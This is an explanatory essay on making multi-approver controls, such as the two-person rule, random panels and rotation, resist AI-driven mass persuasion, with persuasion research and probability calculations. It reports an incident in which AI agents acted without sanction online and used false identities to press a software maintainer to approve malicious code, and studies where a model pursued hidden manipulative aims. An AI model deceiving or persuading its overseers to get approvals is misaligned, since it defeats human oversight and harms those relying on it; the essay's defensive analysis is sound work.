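# Choosing, rotating and separating approvers to resist mass persuasion

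## Why important actions need several approvers, and what mass persuasion changes

Actions that are dangerous or hard to undo can be safeguarded by requiring a set number of people to consent before anyone carries them out. Banks apply this rule to large payments, armed forces to the release of nuclear weapons, and companies to changes in their most sensitive computer systems. It is commonly called dual control, dual authorisation or the two-person rule. Security engineers treat it as a form of separation of duty, which Lampson's *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* defines as trusting two different people only when they act together.

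Requiring several approvers assumes that an attacker seeking a wrongful approval may win over one person, but not everyone whose consent is required. An AI system that can hold separate conversations with many people at once puts that assumption in doubt. Organisations can strengthen a group of approvers by choosing them by lot, drawing them from separate institutions, pairing rivals, replacing them at intervals, screening them, or limiting the material they all read. Most of these methods are old, and organisations developed them against attackers who had to influence people one at a time.

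### A bank transfer and an AI agent

A company wiring several million dollars to a supplier might require one employee to enter the payment and a second to release it. Baker Boyer, an American bank, advises business customers that this arrangement helps against outside criminals, fraud by the company's own staff, and mistakes. Banks face similar expectations. Examiners using *Wire Transfers* (2024), a checklist from the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, check whether a bank's policies specify who may initiate a transfer, who may approve it, and up to what limit.

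Money is difficult to get back once it has been sent. In August 2020 Citigroup meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but instead paid off the whole $894 million loan three years early. Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers did not. Citigroup waited two years for a ruling that it could recover about $500 million (Insurance Journal, *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer*, 2022).

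An organisation makes a comparable decision when it widens the permissions of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. An agent that could only read the company's accounts might then be able to make payments or delete records. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model) is more extreme because nobody can recall the copies.

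An *approver* is a person whose consent the rules require before a specified action can go ahead. The *pool* is everyone eligible to be an approver, and the *panel* is the approvers who decide one particular request. An *approval threshold* of k of n means that at least k of the n panel members must consent. For example, a company might have forty managers eligible to release large payments, pick three of them for each payment, and require two of the three to agree. The pool then has forty members, the panel has three, and the threshold is 2 of 3.

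A *compromised approver* is one who will consent to the attacker's request because of the attacker's influence, whether or not the approver knows it. This includes a manager who took a bribe and a manager who sincerely thinks the payment is proper because the attacker arranged for her to think so. A *compromised panel* has enough compromised approvers to meet the threshold, which is two in the example.

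This definition depends on the meaning of "attacker", because everyone who asks for approval tries to persuade, and an approver who is persuaded by a good argument has done the job well. An attacker here is someone who seeks an approval that the rule exists to prevent. The approvers may be unable to tell at the time whether they are dealing with one.

### Three ways to obtain a wrongful approval

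The oldest way to get a wrongful approval is to bribe or threaten the approver, who then approves something they know is wrong. The attacker has to find out who the approvers are and approach each one separately, and anyone who refuses may report the approach. With a second approver, the attacker has to bribe or threaten another person and risk exposure again. *Separation of Duties*, a Missouri Office of Administration standard for that state's agencies, bases this control on the principle that authorised people are much less likely to conspire than one of them is to misbehave alone.

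Deceiving one named person works differently, because the approver believes the request is genuine. In business email compromise, for example, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to get an employee to send money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses from this crime at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. An additional approver helps here too, because a story that fits one employee's duties and acquaintances may not fit a colleague's, and the colleague may phone the supplier to check. *Targeted persuasion* is influence aimed at identified approvers in this way.

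AI agents have already tried to pressure a real person into approving a harmful change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all between 25 and 28 July 2026. The most serious case involved an open-source project, where anyone may propose a change to the software and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. An agent used false identities to press a maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

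AISI notes that it had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, it says, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its limits, although agents also overstepped in runs with adequate instructions. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent took the situation for a fictional test. It has found no resulting harm. The public account comes largely from AISI itself, which declined interview requests from Scientific American when the magazine covered the incident.

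Even so, nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. It needed approval from a person who could refuse, so it tried to change that person's answer. Ordinary vigilance was enough to stop it this time, though AISI judges that the margin was narrow in several cases. The case is evidence about targeted persuasion of one approver, but it provides little evidence about whether a system could persuade hundreds. The false identities do matter for panels, because an approver who trusts a request more when other people seem to support it needs a way to check that those people exist.

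*Mass persuasion* is influence that reaches most or all of the pool. The attacker doesn't need to know who will be chosen and can finish before anyone convenes a panel. The attacker also doesn't have to lie about the action itself. Suppose that over several months the forty managers come to believe that agents with payment rights are safe, and that colleagues who object are merely obstructive. When the request arrives, the three managers on the panel may read every document, understand what they are approving, and approve it in good faith.

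Governments, newspapers and advertisers have long tried to persuade whole populations, mostly with one message for everybody. An AI system could reach as many people while tailoring the conversation to each one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as much as human-written content does. This makes the risk worth planning for, though it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

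Missouri's principle about conspiracy can be true here and still give no protection, because one source has compromised all the managers without any conspiracy among them. They may never have discussed the matter with one another.

### Which attacks the existing defences fit

Official guidance on dual authorisation mainly concerns corrupt insiders. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it in a catalogue of security controls for organisations. NIST presents the control as a way to reduce insider threats, and suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, in an entry reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. Its related entry on separation of duties, available in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, refers to reducing malevolent activity "without collusion". NIST thus acknowledges a limit to the control, which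 is that approvers may agree among themselves to do wrong.

The other defences have varied histories, which the table simplifies. It shows how each defence works, which attack it fits best, and how mass persuasion could bypass it.

| Defence | How it works | Attack it fits best | How mass persuasion could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | A second person must consent | Bribery, threat or deception of one person | The same message reaches both people |
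| Sortition (filling a panel by lot) | Nobody knows who will decide until the draw | Bribery, threat or deception of a named person | The attacker does not need names |
| Stratified draw from separate institutions | Each of several pools supplies a set number of approvers | Pressure through one employer or government | The message succeeds in every institution |
| Pairing rivals | Each approver has a motive to find fault with what the other accepts | Collusion, and deception that a hostile reader would notice | The message appeals to both sides |
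| Rotation (replacing approvers after a fixed or unpredictable term) | Corrupt relationships have less time to form | Bribery and collusion | Successors come from the same pool |
| Screening | The organisation excludes people with debts, ties or other weak points | Bribery and threat | A persuaded person has nothing suspicious on record |
| Sequestration (isolating decision-makers from outside information and contact until they have decided) | Outsiders cannot reach the panel | Private approaches, and publicity during the case | Persuasion came before the isolation began |

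Sequestering jurors is the partial exception to the general pattern. Courts have used it to keep jurors away from press coverage, which reaches everyone, as well as from people who might approach them. But it begins only after the jurors are chosen, so it can't protect them from earlier coverage.

The older defences are still useful. When approvers are drawn by lot, an attacker can't target them individually and has to persuade the whole pool. This helps as long as persuading the whole pool remains hard. Separate institutions and rival interests may also protect against persuasion, not just bribery, if people in different positions respond differently to the same message.

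### Different people without independent judgements

An organisation can require its approvers to be different people and still not get independent judgements. A recent proposal for AI agents shows this clearly because its rules are so exact. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) sets out a procedure for approving an agent's actions before it takes them. It is one individual's Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft, dated September 2026, has no standing as a standard and, under its own terms, can be cited only as work in progress.

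Schrock aims to prevent a compromised agent or a single coerced approver from causing an irreversible action alone. The organisation first writes a policy that names the eligible approvers and their roles, and sets how many must sign and how soon after the first signature the others must follow (within fifteen minutes by default). In Schrock's example, a programme officer, an authorising official and an inspector general must all sign. Software turns the proposed action into a digital fingerprint, and each approver uses a key on their own device to sign a statement containing that fingerprint.

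A program then checks the signatures. All of them must be valid and refer to the same action, and each signer must be on the list in the right role. By default, no person can count twice or approve their own request. The same key can never count twice under any settings, which catches a single device enrolled under two names. Enough people must have signed within the time limit. If any check fails, the program withholds approval.

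These checks cover who signed, what they signed, how many signed and when, but none can establish why they agreed. Schrock acknowledges that the signatures do not prove understanding or voluntary approval, and that the procedure cannot stop the required number of people from colluding or an attacker from coercing all of them at once. Extra approvers can make matters worse if they sign without reading, since in a larger group nobody may feel responsible for the decision. Schrock suggests recording how long each approver spent on the request, so that an auditor can later spot hasty signatures.

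Mass persuasion would get past all of these safeguards. Three officials with three keys could each read the request slowly and still approve it because of the same earlier influence. The fifteen-minute time limit does not help much either. It restricts an attacker who hopes to persuade the remaining approvers after the first has signed, but not one who persuaded the pool a month ago.

One remedy in the draft may make the approvers' judgements less independent. A dishonest operator of the approval software could show different approvers different versions of the request, so for high-value approvals in a fixed order, Schrock recommends showing each approver what the earlier ones decided. That makes it harder to misinform people separately, but it also gives later approvers a reason to follow the first, so a compromised first approver could lead the others to err too. This is a small instance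 of *correlated influence*, meaning influence that makes approvers likely to err together, so that one compromised approver makes others more likely.

Computer engineers face a similar problem when they run several copies of a service so that a fault in one does not stop the whole service. Schneider, in *Schneider on Security*, observes that physically separate copies tend to fail independently, but that an attack which defeats one copy would probably defeat the others if repeated. Approvers vary more than copies of a program do, and an argument that persuades one manager may irritate the next. But approvers who share a profession, follow the same news and consult the same AI assistant may be more alike than their job titles suggest.

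### Two quantities to lower

Defences against mass persuasion can reduce the share of approvers who are compromised, or their tendency to be compromised together. That tendency can greatly change the risk even when the share stays the same. Suppose that all three members of a panel must consent, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being compromised. If they are compromised independently, an attacker compromises the whole panel once in a thousand attempts. If a single message convinces either all of them or none, the attacker succeeds once in ten attempts, and the two additional approvers add no protection.

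Screening is mainly meant to lower the share of approvers in the pool who are compromised. Drawing approvers from separate institutions, or pairing rivals, is mainly meant to stop them from being compromised together. Limiting what they read in common might do some of each. Choosing by lot alone does neither within the pool, because a fair draw will on average select compromised approvers in the same proportion as the pool.

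## How widely one AI system can shift opinion

The share of an approver pool that an AI system could compromise depends on how far the system can shift opinion and whether it can persuade different kinds of people. Researchers have recently measured both, though with members of the public rather than approvers.

Until 2026 it was unclear whether AI systems persuade better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier experiments and found too little evidence to conclude that there was an overall difference. In the largest test since then, recent models were more persuasive than people who persuade professionally or competitively.

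### Four experiments against human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, publicly fixing the design and main analysis before collecting data. Several of the researchers work at AISI, which also funded the study.

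In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 (full disagreement) to 100 (full agreement), then rated it again after a typed conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. Comparing the other groups with this one separates the effect of persuasion from the effects of chatting with a machine or answering the same question twice.

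The researchers gave most of the human persuaders a lot of help, including cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the policy positions that everyone argued for. The table shows effects in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Effect compared with control | AI's lead over them |
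|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

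The AI systems moved opinion about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

That 48% is a better measure of what an attacker needs than the average shift, because an approver who becomes less hostile to a request but still refuses it is no use to the attacker. Slightly more than half of the opponents did not switch sides, and those who did had nothing to lose by changing their minds about a national policy.

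In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message in about a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. In another version of the experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

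The slower AI still persuaded people. It tied with debaters who moved opinion by 9.7 points, so its own effect must have been about the same size, only around 30% smaller than the unrestricted AI's. An organisation that limited the length and speed of AI messages to its approvers would therefore make an attacker's system less persuasive but would not stop it from persuading them. Even the slowed AI can hold many conversations at once, unlike a coached debater.

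The researchers think the advantage came from the amount of information in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the slower one about 12, and persuaders who made more claims generally changed more minds. The claims did not have to be true, and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false. An approver with access to the company's records could check some of the claims, but 37 is a lot to check in a quarter of an hour.

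### Whether everyone moves alike

Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which gave 49 groups. In 45 of these, the AI outperformed the human persuaders by a statistically significant margin.

This result compares AI with human persuaders, so a group could show a large lead because the AI did especially well with it or because the humans did especially badly. The significant leads also varied, from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The result therefore doesn't show that AI has the same effect on nearly everyone. In the other four groups, the AI had no clear lead, but it may still have persuaded people about as well as a human did.

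The size of the lead clearly varied with two characteristics, prior attitude and knowledge of the issue. The lead was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those whose agreement was fairly high (the 75th), perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. It was 7.0 points among the less informed and 5.4 among the better informed. Neither scepticism nor knowledge made people immune, which weakens the case for appointing a well-informed sceptic to protect a panel.

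The idea that different groups respond alike to persuasion is older than these AI systems. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, a 2021 draft of his book on American public opinion, the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that a political argument moves supporters and opponents in the same direction and by about the same amount, so they still disagree afterwards. The strong version of this claim, that an argument has exactly the same effect on everyone, is false, as some of his own experiments show. The weak version is that arguments don't backfire by pushing opponents further away, and he found no case of backfiring in his experiments.

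Coppock makes an exception for messages about who supports a policy. Telling Americans that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually makes Republicans like it more and Democrats like it less. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that an AI system is less persuasive when people see it as politically biased. These findings offer some support for drawing approvers from different camps, but an attacker who knows about them can leave out the party labels and stick to arguments.

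Even a campaign that shifts every approver's attitude by the same amount will not necessarily change every approver's decision. Suppose each of the forty managers in the earlier example has some level of support, from 0 to 100, for letting an AI agent make payments, and consents if it is above 50. A campaign then raises everyone's support by 13 points. Only the managers who started between 37 and 50 change their answer. If the managers were spread evenly along the scale, that would be about five of the forty. If most of them were mildly cautious and started in the forties, the same campaign would win over most of the pool.

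Averages also hide differences between individuals. A mean shift of 13 points could come from everyone moving by 13, or from a quarter of people moving by 52 while the rest don't move. Comparing group averages can't distinguish these cases if every group has the same mix of persuadable and stubborn people. The published results are therefore little help in estimating how strongly one person's conversion predicts another's, which is what a panel designer would most like to know.

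### Differences by subject and country

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exaggerating a danger or inventing a deadline.

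The researchers gave the model a hidden aim, such as steering the participant towards a riskier investment fund. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they told it not to deceive. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI. The cards were also a form of persuasion, so they were a harder standard to beat than a chat about a neutral topic.

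Among people who at first preferred the other option, 65% of those who talked to the manipulative version about investments switched sides, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. For public policy the figures were about 49% and 31%, and for supplements 55% and 46%. The odds ratios were 3.44 for investments, 2.10 for public policy and 1.42 for supplements, where 1 would mean that the AI did no better than the cards.

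The model's weaker result on health may have causes other than the subject itself. The health cards were written as customer reviews and were unusually convincing, and participants found the model more repetitive on health. Still, the variation between subjects is a reason not to assume that results from political conversations apply to a payment request or to the release of a model's weights.

In the policy conversations, people changed sides about as often whether or not the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. Another AI model rated the replies and found such tactics in 30% of them when the researchers had asked for manipulation, compared with 9% otherwise. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion. Training approvers to notice scare tactics would do little against a system that persuades without them.

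Results for India differed from those for the UK or the US in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons, and British and American results differed from each other less often. In the health and policy experiments, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen an existing belief but more likely to commit to an action, such as signing a petition. These comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who only read the cards, so they show that populations behave differently in such experiments, but not whether the AI has more influence in one country than in another. They are therefore weak evidence for recruiting approvers internationally, but they suggest that a test in one country may not predict results in another.

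### How long the effects last

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate their policy positions again, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 did. Among these people, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect after about four and a half months. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but it covers a much longer period than most persuasion research. In the experiments Coppock describes, which used articles, advertisements and similar material, a third to a half of the effect remained after ten days.

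So a single conversation held months before a request would probably be of little use to an attacker, but one held the previous week could be useful, since the approver's changed opinion only has to last until they sign. An attacker could also hold repeated conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether these preserve or increase the effect. For staff who use an AI assistant every working day, that may matter more than any result from a 14-minute chat.

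People's opinions may also shift without any attacker. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, participants' opinions moved even when the researchers had not instructed the AI to persuade. The effects did not differ significantly by gender or age.

### Opinions and approvals

All the participants in the AI experiments were ordinary volunteers, mostly from online survey platforms. The "decision-makers" in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), who chose with help from a person or from GPT-5, were also members of the public doing a paid online task. A search of recent preprints found no experiment in which an AI system tried to persuade officials or professionals, including people whose job is to approve payments or system changes.

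The nearest evidence on professionals comes from a newspaper opinion piece in favour of a flat-rate income tax. Coppock and two colleagues showed it to online workers and to policy professionals, including political staff, journalists and lawyers in Washington. The professionals moved about half as far as the online workers. On a seven-point scale, Republican professionals shifted by 0.52 points and Democratic professionals by 0.29, compared with 1.13 and 0.54 for the online workers. The study included 518 professionals, so the estimates for them are rough, and the one for Democrats is compatible with no effect. Less than half of the professionals' shift remained ten days later.

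Approving a payment also differs from holding an opinion about tax. The approver has rules to apply and documents to check, may lose a job over a bad decision, and can usually refuse or ask a colleague easily. These things should make approvers harder to persuade than survey volunteers. But an approver who has come to see a rule as pointless may apply it carelessly, and a survey about the rule might not reveal this. Attitudes are an uncertain guide to actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier study of petition-signing, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated.

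A more relevant experiment would test whether trained payment staff, after talking with an AI system for several weeks, release a mock payment that their own rules forbid.

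## Calculating the chance that a panel is compromised

The chance that a panel is compromised depends on how many people in the pool an attacker has already won over, how the organisation picks the panel, and how many panel members must consent. It can be calculated with elementary probability. The examples use illustrative shares of compromised approvers because nobody has measured the share in a real pool.

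### A pool with a known number of compromised members

Suppose a company has 100 managers who may approve large payments. It picks three at random for each payment, and all three must consent. There are 161,700 possible panels. If an attacker has compromised 10 of the managers, 120 of these panels consist entirely of compromised people, so the chance of drawing one is about 0.07%. If the attacker has compromised 60 managers, six times as many, there are 34,220 such panels and the chance is about 21%, nearly 300 times as large.

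If an attacker compromised 48 of the 100 managers, the chance of a compromised panel would be about 11%. The 48 matches the percentage of initial opponents whom the AI won over in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The result gives a sense of scale and is not a forecast.

If C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b people from a, the first two results are C(10, 3)/C(100, 3) and C(60, 3)/C(100, 3). More generally, let the pool have N members, M of them compromised, and let the panel have n members, k of whom must consent. Then:

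chance of a compromised panel = the sum, for x from k to n, of C(M, x) × C(N − M, n − x) / C(N, n)

Each term is the chance that exactly x panel members are compromised, and these chances form a hypergeometric distribution. If the company needed only two of the panel's three managers to consent, the risk would be 2.6% with 10 compromised managers and 65% with 60.

Engineers often simplify the calculation by treating the pool as infinite, so that drawing one person does not change the odds for the next, as *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* (2021) describes. If a tenth of the pool is compromised, the chance that all three required approvers are compromised is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, instead of 0.07%. The difference shrinks as the pool grows.

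A fixed panel with publicly known members is much weaker against targeted persuasion than a randomly drawn one. Once an attacker has persuaded the fixed panel's three members, every request goes through. If the company instead draws each panel at random from 100 managers, three compromised managers will make up the whole panel an average of once in 161,700 draws. To have an even chance of controlling a whole panel, the attacker would have to compromise about 80 of the 100 managers, which may take far more effort than persuading three.

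These figures are for a single draw. If the company draws a new panel whenever someone resubmits a refused request, a 21% chance becomes 51% over three attempts. It would do better to send the request back to the panel that refused it.

### What a random draw leaves unchanged

A random draw hides who will serve, but on average the panel has the same compromised share as the pool. In a fair draw of n people from a pool of N, each member has an n/N chance of serving. If M members of the pool are compromised, the panel will include M × n/N compromised people on average. Dividing by the panel's size, n, gives M/N, the compromised share of the pool. The company cannot change this average by drawing later, more often or in greater secrecy, and if the campaign has won over everyone in the pool, every possible panel is compromised.

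Drawing the panel at random gives no more protection than a fixed panel against a campaign that persuades managers without regard to who serves. Suppose the same three managers always serve, and the campaign persuades 60 of the 100 managers, with any 60 equally likely. The chance that all three are among them is 60/100 × 59/99 × 58/98, or 21%. This is the same as for a random panel, because it makes no difference whether the panel or the group of persuaded managers is chosen at random.

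That comparison assumes that all the managers are equally easy to persuade. If the fixed panel were the company's three most stubborn managers, replacing it with a random draw would make mass persuasion more effective, because the managers drawn would, on average, be easier to persuade. A draw would help if the fixed panel were unusually gullible.

### Larger panels under majority rule

The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem appears to support adding approvers to a panel. It assumes that each voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing the right answer, and that voters choose independently. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

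By the same mathematics, if more than half of the pool is compromised, a larger panel deciding by majority is more likely to be compromised.

To see why, take a panel with an odd number of members and add two more, drawn from a very large pool in which a share p is compromised. The two newcomers can change the result only if the existing members are split by a single vote. Call the size of the original panel 2s − 1, so that s members form a majority. If exactly s are compromised, two uncompromised newcomers rescue the panel. If exactly s − 1 are, two compromised newcomers tip it the other way. Subtracting the first chance from the second gives the change in risk:

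C(2s − 1, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^s × (2p − 1)

Everything except the last bracket is positive, so as the panel grows, the risk rises if p is above one half and falls if p is below it. If 60% of a very large pool is compromised, one approver chosen at random has a 60% chance of being compromised. The chance that a majority is compromised is 65% for a panel of three, 75% for a panel of eleven and about 98% for a panel of 101. If 40% of the pool is compromised, the risks for the same panel sizes are 40%, 35%, 25% and 2%.

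This reversal does not occur when the panel must be unanimous. Even with 60% of the pool compromised, the chance that every approver on the panel is compromised falls from 22% with three approvers to 0.4% with eleven, provided that each is compromised independently of the others.

*Binding of Endpoints to Identifiers by On-Chain Proofs* (Pennino, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for thresholds between a majority and unanimity. The chance of a compromised panel is about one half when the compromised share of the pool equals the fraction of the panel that must consent, and close to zero when the share is below three quarters of that fraction. The rule works only for fairly large panels. A panel of three that needs two consents has a threshold of two thirds, and three quarters of that is one half. With half the pool compromised, the panel's risk is 50% rather than close to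 zero.

### Committee sizes in distributed computing

The most detailed calculations of this kind come from the design of blockchains, which are shared records maintained by many computers whose operators do not trust one another. Some designs divide the computers at random into committees, each responsible for part of the record. The designers must make each committee large enough that an attacker who controls some of the computers is very unlikely to dominate any committee.

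In *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding*, Dang, Dinh and colleagues (2018) consider an attacker who controls 25% of the computers. They want the chance that a committee of these computers fails to be at most 2^-20, or about one in a million. With the usual method of reaching agreement, a committee is safe only while fewer than about a third of its members are compromised, so it needs more than 600 members to meet that target. Special hardware that stops a computer from sending contradictory messages to different members raises the limit to about half, so 80 members are enough.

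The required size falls so sharply because the committee's tolerance is further above the attacker's share. Requiring unanimity reduces the required size further. If a quarter of a very large pool is compromised, the chance that ten independent approvers are all compromised is (1/4)^10, which equals 2^-20. Under these assumptions, ten people who must all consent would give the same protection as 80 or 600 computers, though any one of them could block the request.

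Other designs use committees of similar size. eth2book's *Part 2* gives a target of 128 members for Ethereum, a large public blockchain. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) calculates that if an attacker controls 1,333 of 4,000 computers, the chance that at least half of a 240-member committee is compromised is below 2.8 in 100 million. If the attacker controlled 60% of the computers, the same formula would give a chance above 99.9%. *A p/2 Adversary Power Resistant Blockchain Sharding Approach* (2020) finds a very high failure rate when an attacker controls half of a pool of 2,000, and gives this as the main reason most such designs are built to withstand attackers who control no more than a third of the pool.

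All of these guarantees therefore depend on a cap on the attacker's share. Dang and colleagues assume that the attacker can corrupt only a fixed fraction of the computers at a time and that each corruption takes a while. *Must the Communication Graph of MPC Protocols be an Expander?* (Boyle, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) studies groups of computers that calculate something together although some may be dishonest. When the attacker can choose victims during the process, the paper's method avoids revealing who sits on its committees, but it still needs a cap, which in the basic version is just under a quarter of all participants. Mass persuasion could push the attacker's share above the cap even if the committee members' names stay hidden.

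### Approvers who err together

The calculations so far treat the compromised share as known, but in practice a company does not know whether a campaign has worked. *Carnot* (2023), another blockchain design, gives the general method, which is to calculate the risk for each possible number of compromised members and average the results, weighted by how likely each number is.

Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of success. If it succeeds, 60 of the 100 managers in the pool are compromised, and otherwise only 5 are. On average, 7.75% of the pool is compromised. A planner who treated three required approvers as independent, each with a 7.75% chance of being compromised, would calculate a risk of about 0.05% that all three are compromised. But if the three are drawn at random, the chance that all are compromised is about 21% when the campaign succeeds and 0.006% when it fails. The correct risk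 is therefore 5% of 21% plus 95% of 0.006%, or about 1.1%, which is about 23 times the planner's figure. About 99% of that risk comes from cases where the campaign succeeds.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even secret votes are correlated when people have seen the same evidence or learned the same way of looking at a problem. In this example, the first manager drawn has a 7.75% chance of being compromised. If she is compromised, the campaign is more likely to have succeeded, so the second manager's chance rises to about 26%. If both are compromised, the third manager's chance is about 54%.

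Researchers who study voting have used a similar model for decades, in which each voter either copies or ignores an "opinion leader". *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a formula for calculating the correlation coefficient from this model. The coefficient is 0 for independent votes and 1 for votes that always match. The model reproduces the campaign example if the leader favours the attacker's request 5% of the time, each manager has a 55% chance of copying the leader, and a manager who ignores the leader has an 11% chance of being compromised anyway. With these numbers, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.20.

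Campaigns need not either succeed or fail outright, and a smoother model lets the compromised share take any value. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, use one called the beta-binomial distribution. If m is the average compromised share and r the correlation between any two approvers, their result implies that the chance that k approvers are all compromised is:

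the product, for i from 0 to k − 1, of [m(1 − r) + ir] / [1 − r + ir]

Each factor is the chance that the next approver is compromised if all the earlier ones are. With m = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the first five factors are 10%, 28%, 40%, 49% and 55%, so each additional approver protects less than the one before. When r is 0, every factor is m. As r approaches 1, every factor after the first approaches 100%, so the panel protects barely better than a single approver.

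| Approvers who must all consent | Chance all are compromised, if independent | Chance all are compromised, with correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 89 (1.1%) |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 334 (0.3%) |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 2,600 (0.04%) |

Going from three approvers to five makes the panel 100 times safer if the approvers are independent, but less than four times safer with the correlation here. The company would need eight correlated approvers to get below the one-in-a-thousand risk of three independent ones.

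Braha and de Aguiar also show how such correlation could develop. In their model, people with no information of their own repeatedly update their votes after meeting either a peer or an advocate who never changes sides. If they always copy the person they meet, the average vote comes to match the balance among the advocates. The correlation is higher when the advocates carry little weight compared with peers, because people then mostly copy one another. In simulations it was also higher in networks where many people copied a few well-connected individuals than in networks where people mainly copied their neighbours. A company whose managers all defer to one respected colleague might therefore have a more correlated pool than you would expect from its organisation chart.

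Even exact values of m and r would not determine the risk. Braha and de Aguiar cite earlier work by Kaniovski showing that different patterns of voting can have the same average and the same correlation between pairs. The campaign example, with an average of 7.75% and a correlation of 0.20, gives a risk of 1.1% for three required approvers and about 0.4% for five. A beta-binomial model with the same average and correlation gives 0.8% for three and 0.2% for five, so the two estimates for five approvers differ by about a factor of two.

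Correlation also limits how much a majority panel gains from adding members. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) says there is little point in adding voters whose votes are highly correlated. In the campaign example, with the same percentages but a very large pool, the risk is 3.9% for a majority panel of three and 3.5% for a majority panel of five. It then rises toward 5% as the panel grows. A very large panel almost always has a compromised majority when the campaign succeeds and almost never when it fails, so its risk is roughly the campaign's chance of success.

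### Blocking a protective action

An attacker may want a refusal instead of an approval. Suppose an AI agent with payment rights starts behaving suspiciously, and suspending it requires all three managers on a panel to agree. The attacker needs only one panel member who believes the suspicion is foolish. If 10 of the 100 managers will refuse because of the attacker's influence, the chance that at least one of them is on the panel is 1 − C(90, 3)/C(100, 3), or 27%. That is about 370 times the chance of a wrongful approval under the same rule.

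Lowering the threshold reduces one risk and raises the other. With 10 of the 100 managers compromised, a panel of three has these risks:

| Consents required | Wrongful approval | Wrongful veto |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.07% | 27% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 1 of 3 | 27% | 0.07% |

Large unanimous panels are especially easy to block. If a quarter of the pool is compromised, the ten approvers who matched the 80-member committee have a 94% chance of including at least one compromised member.

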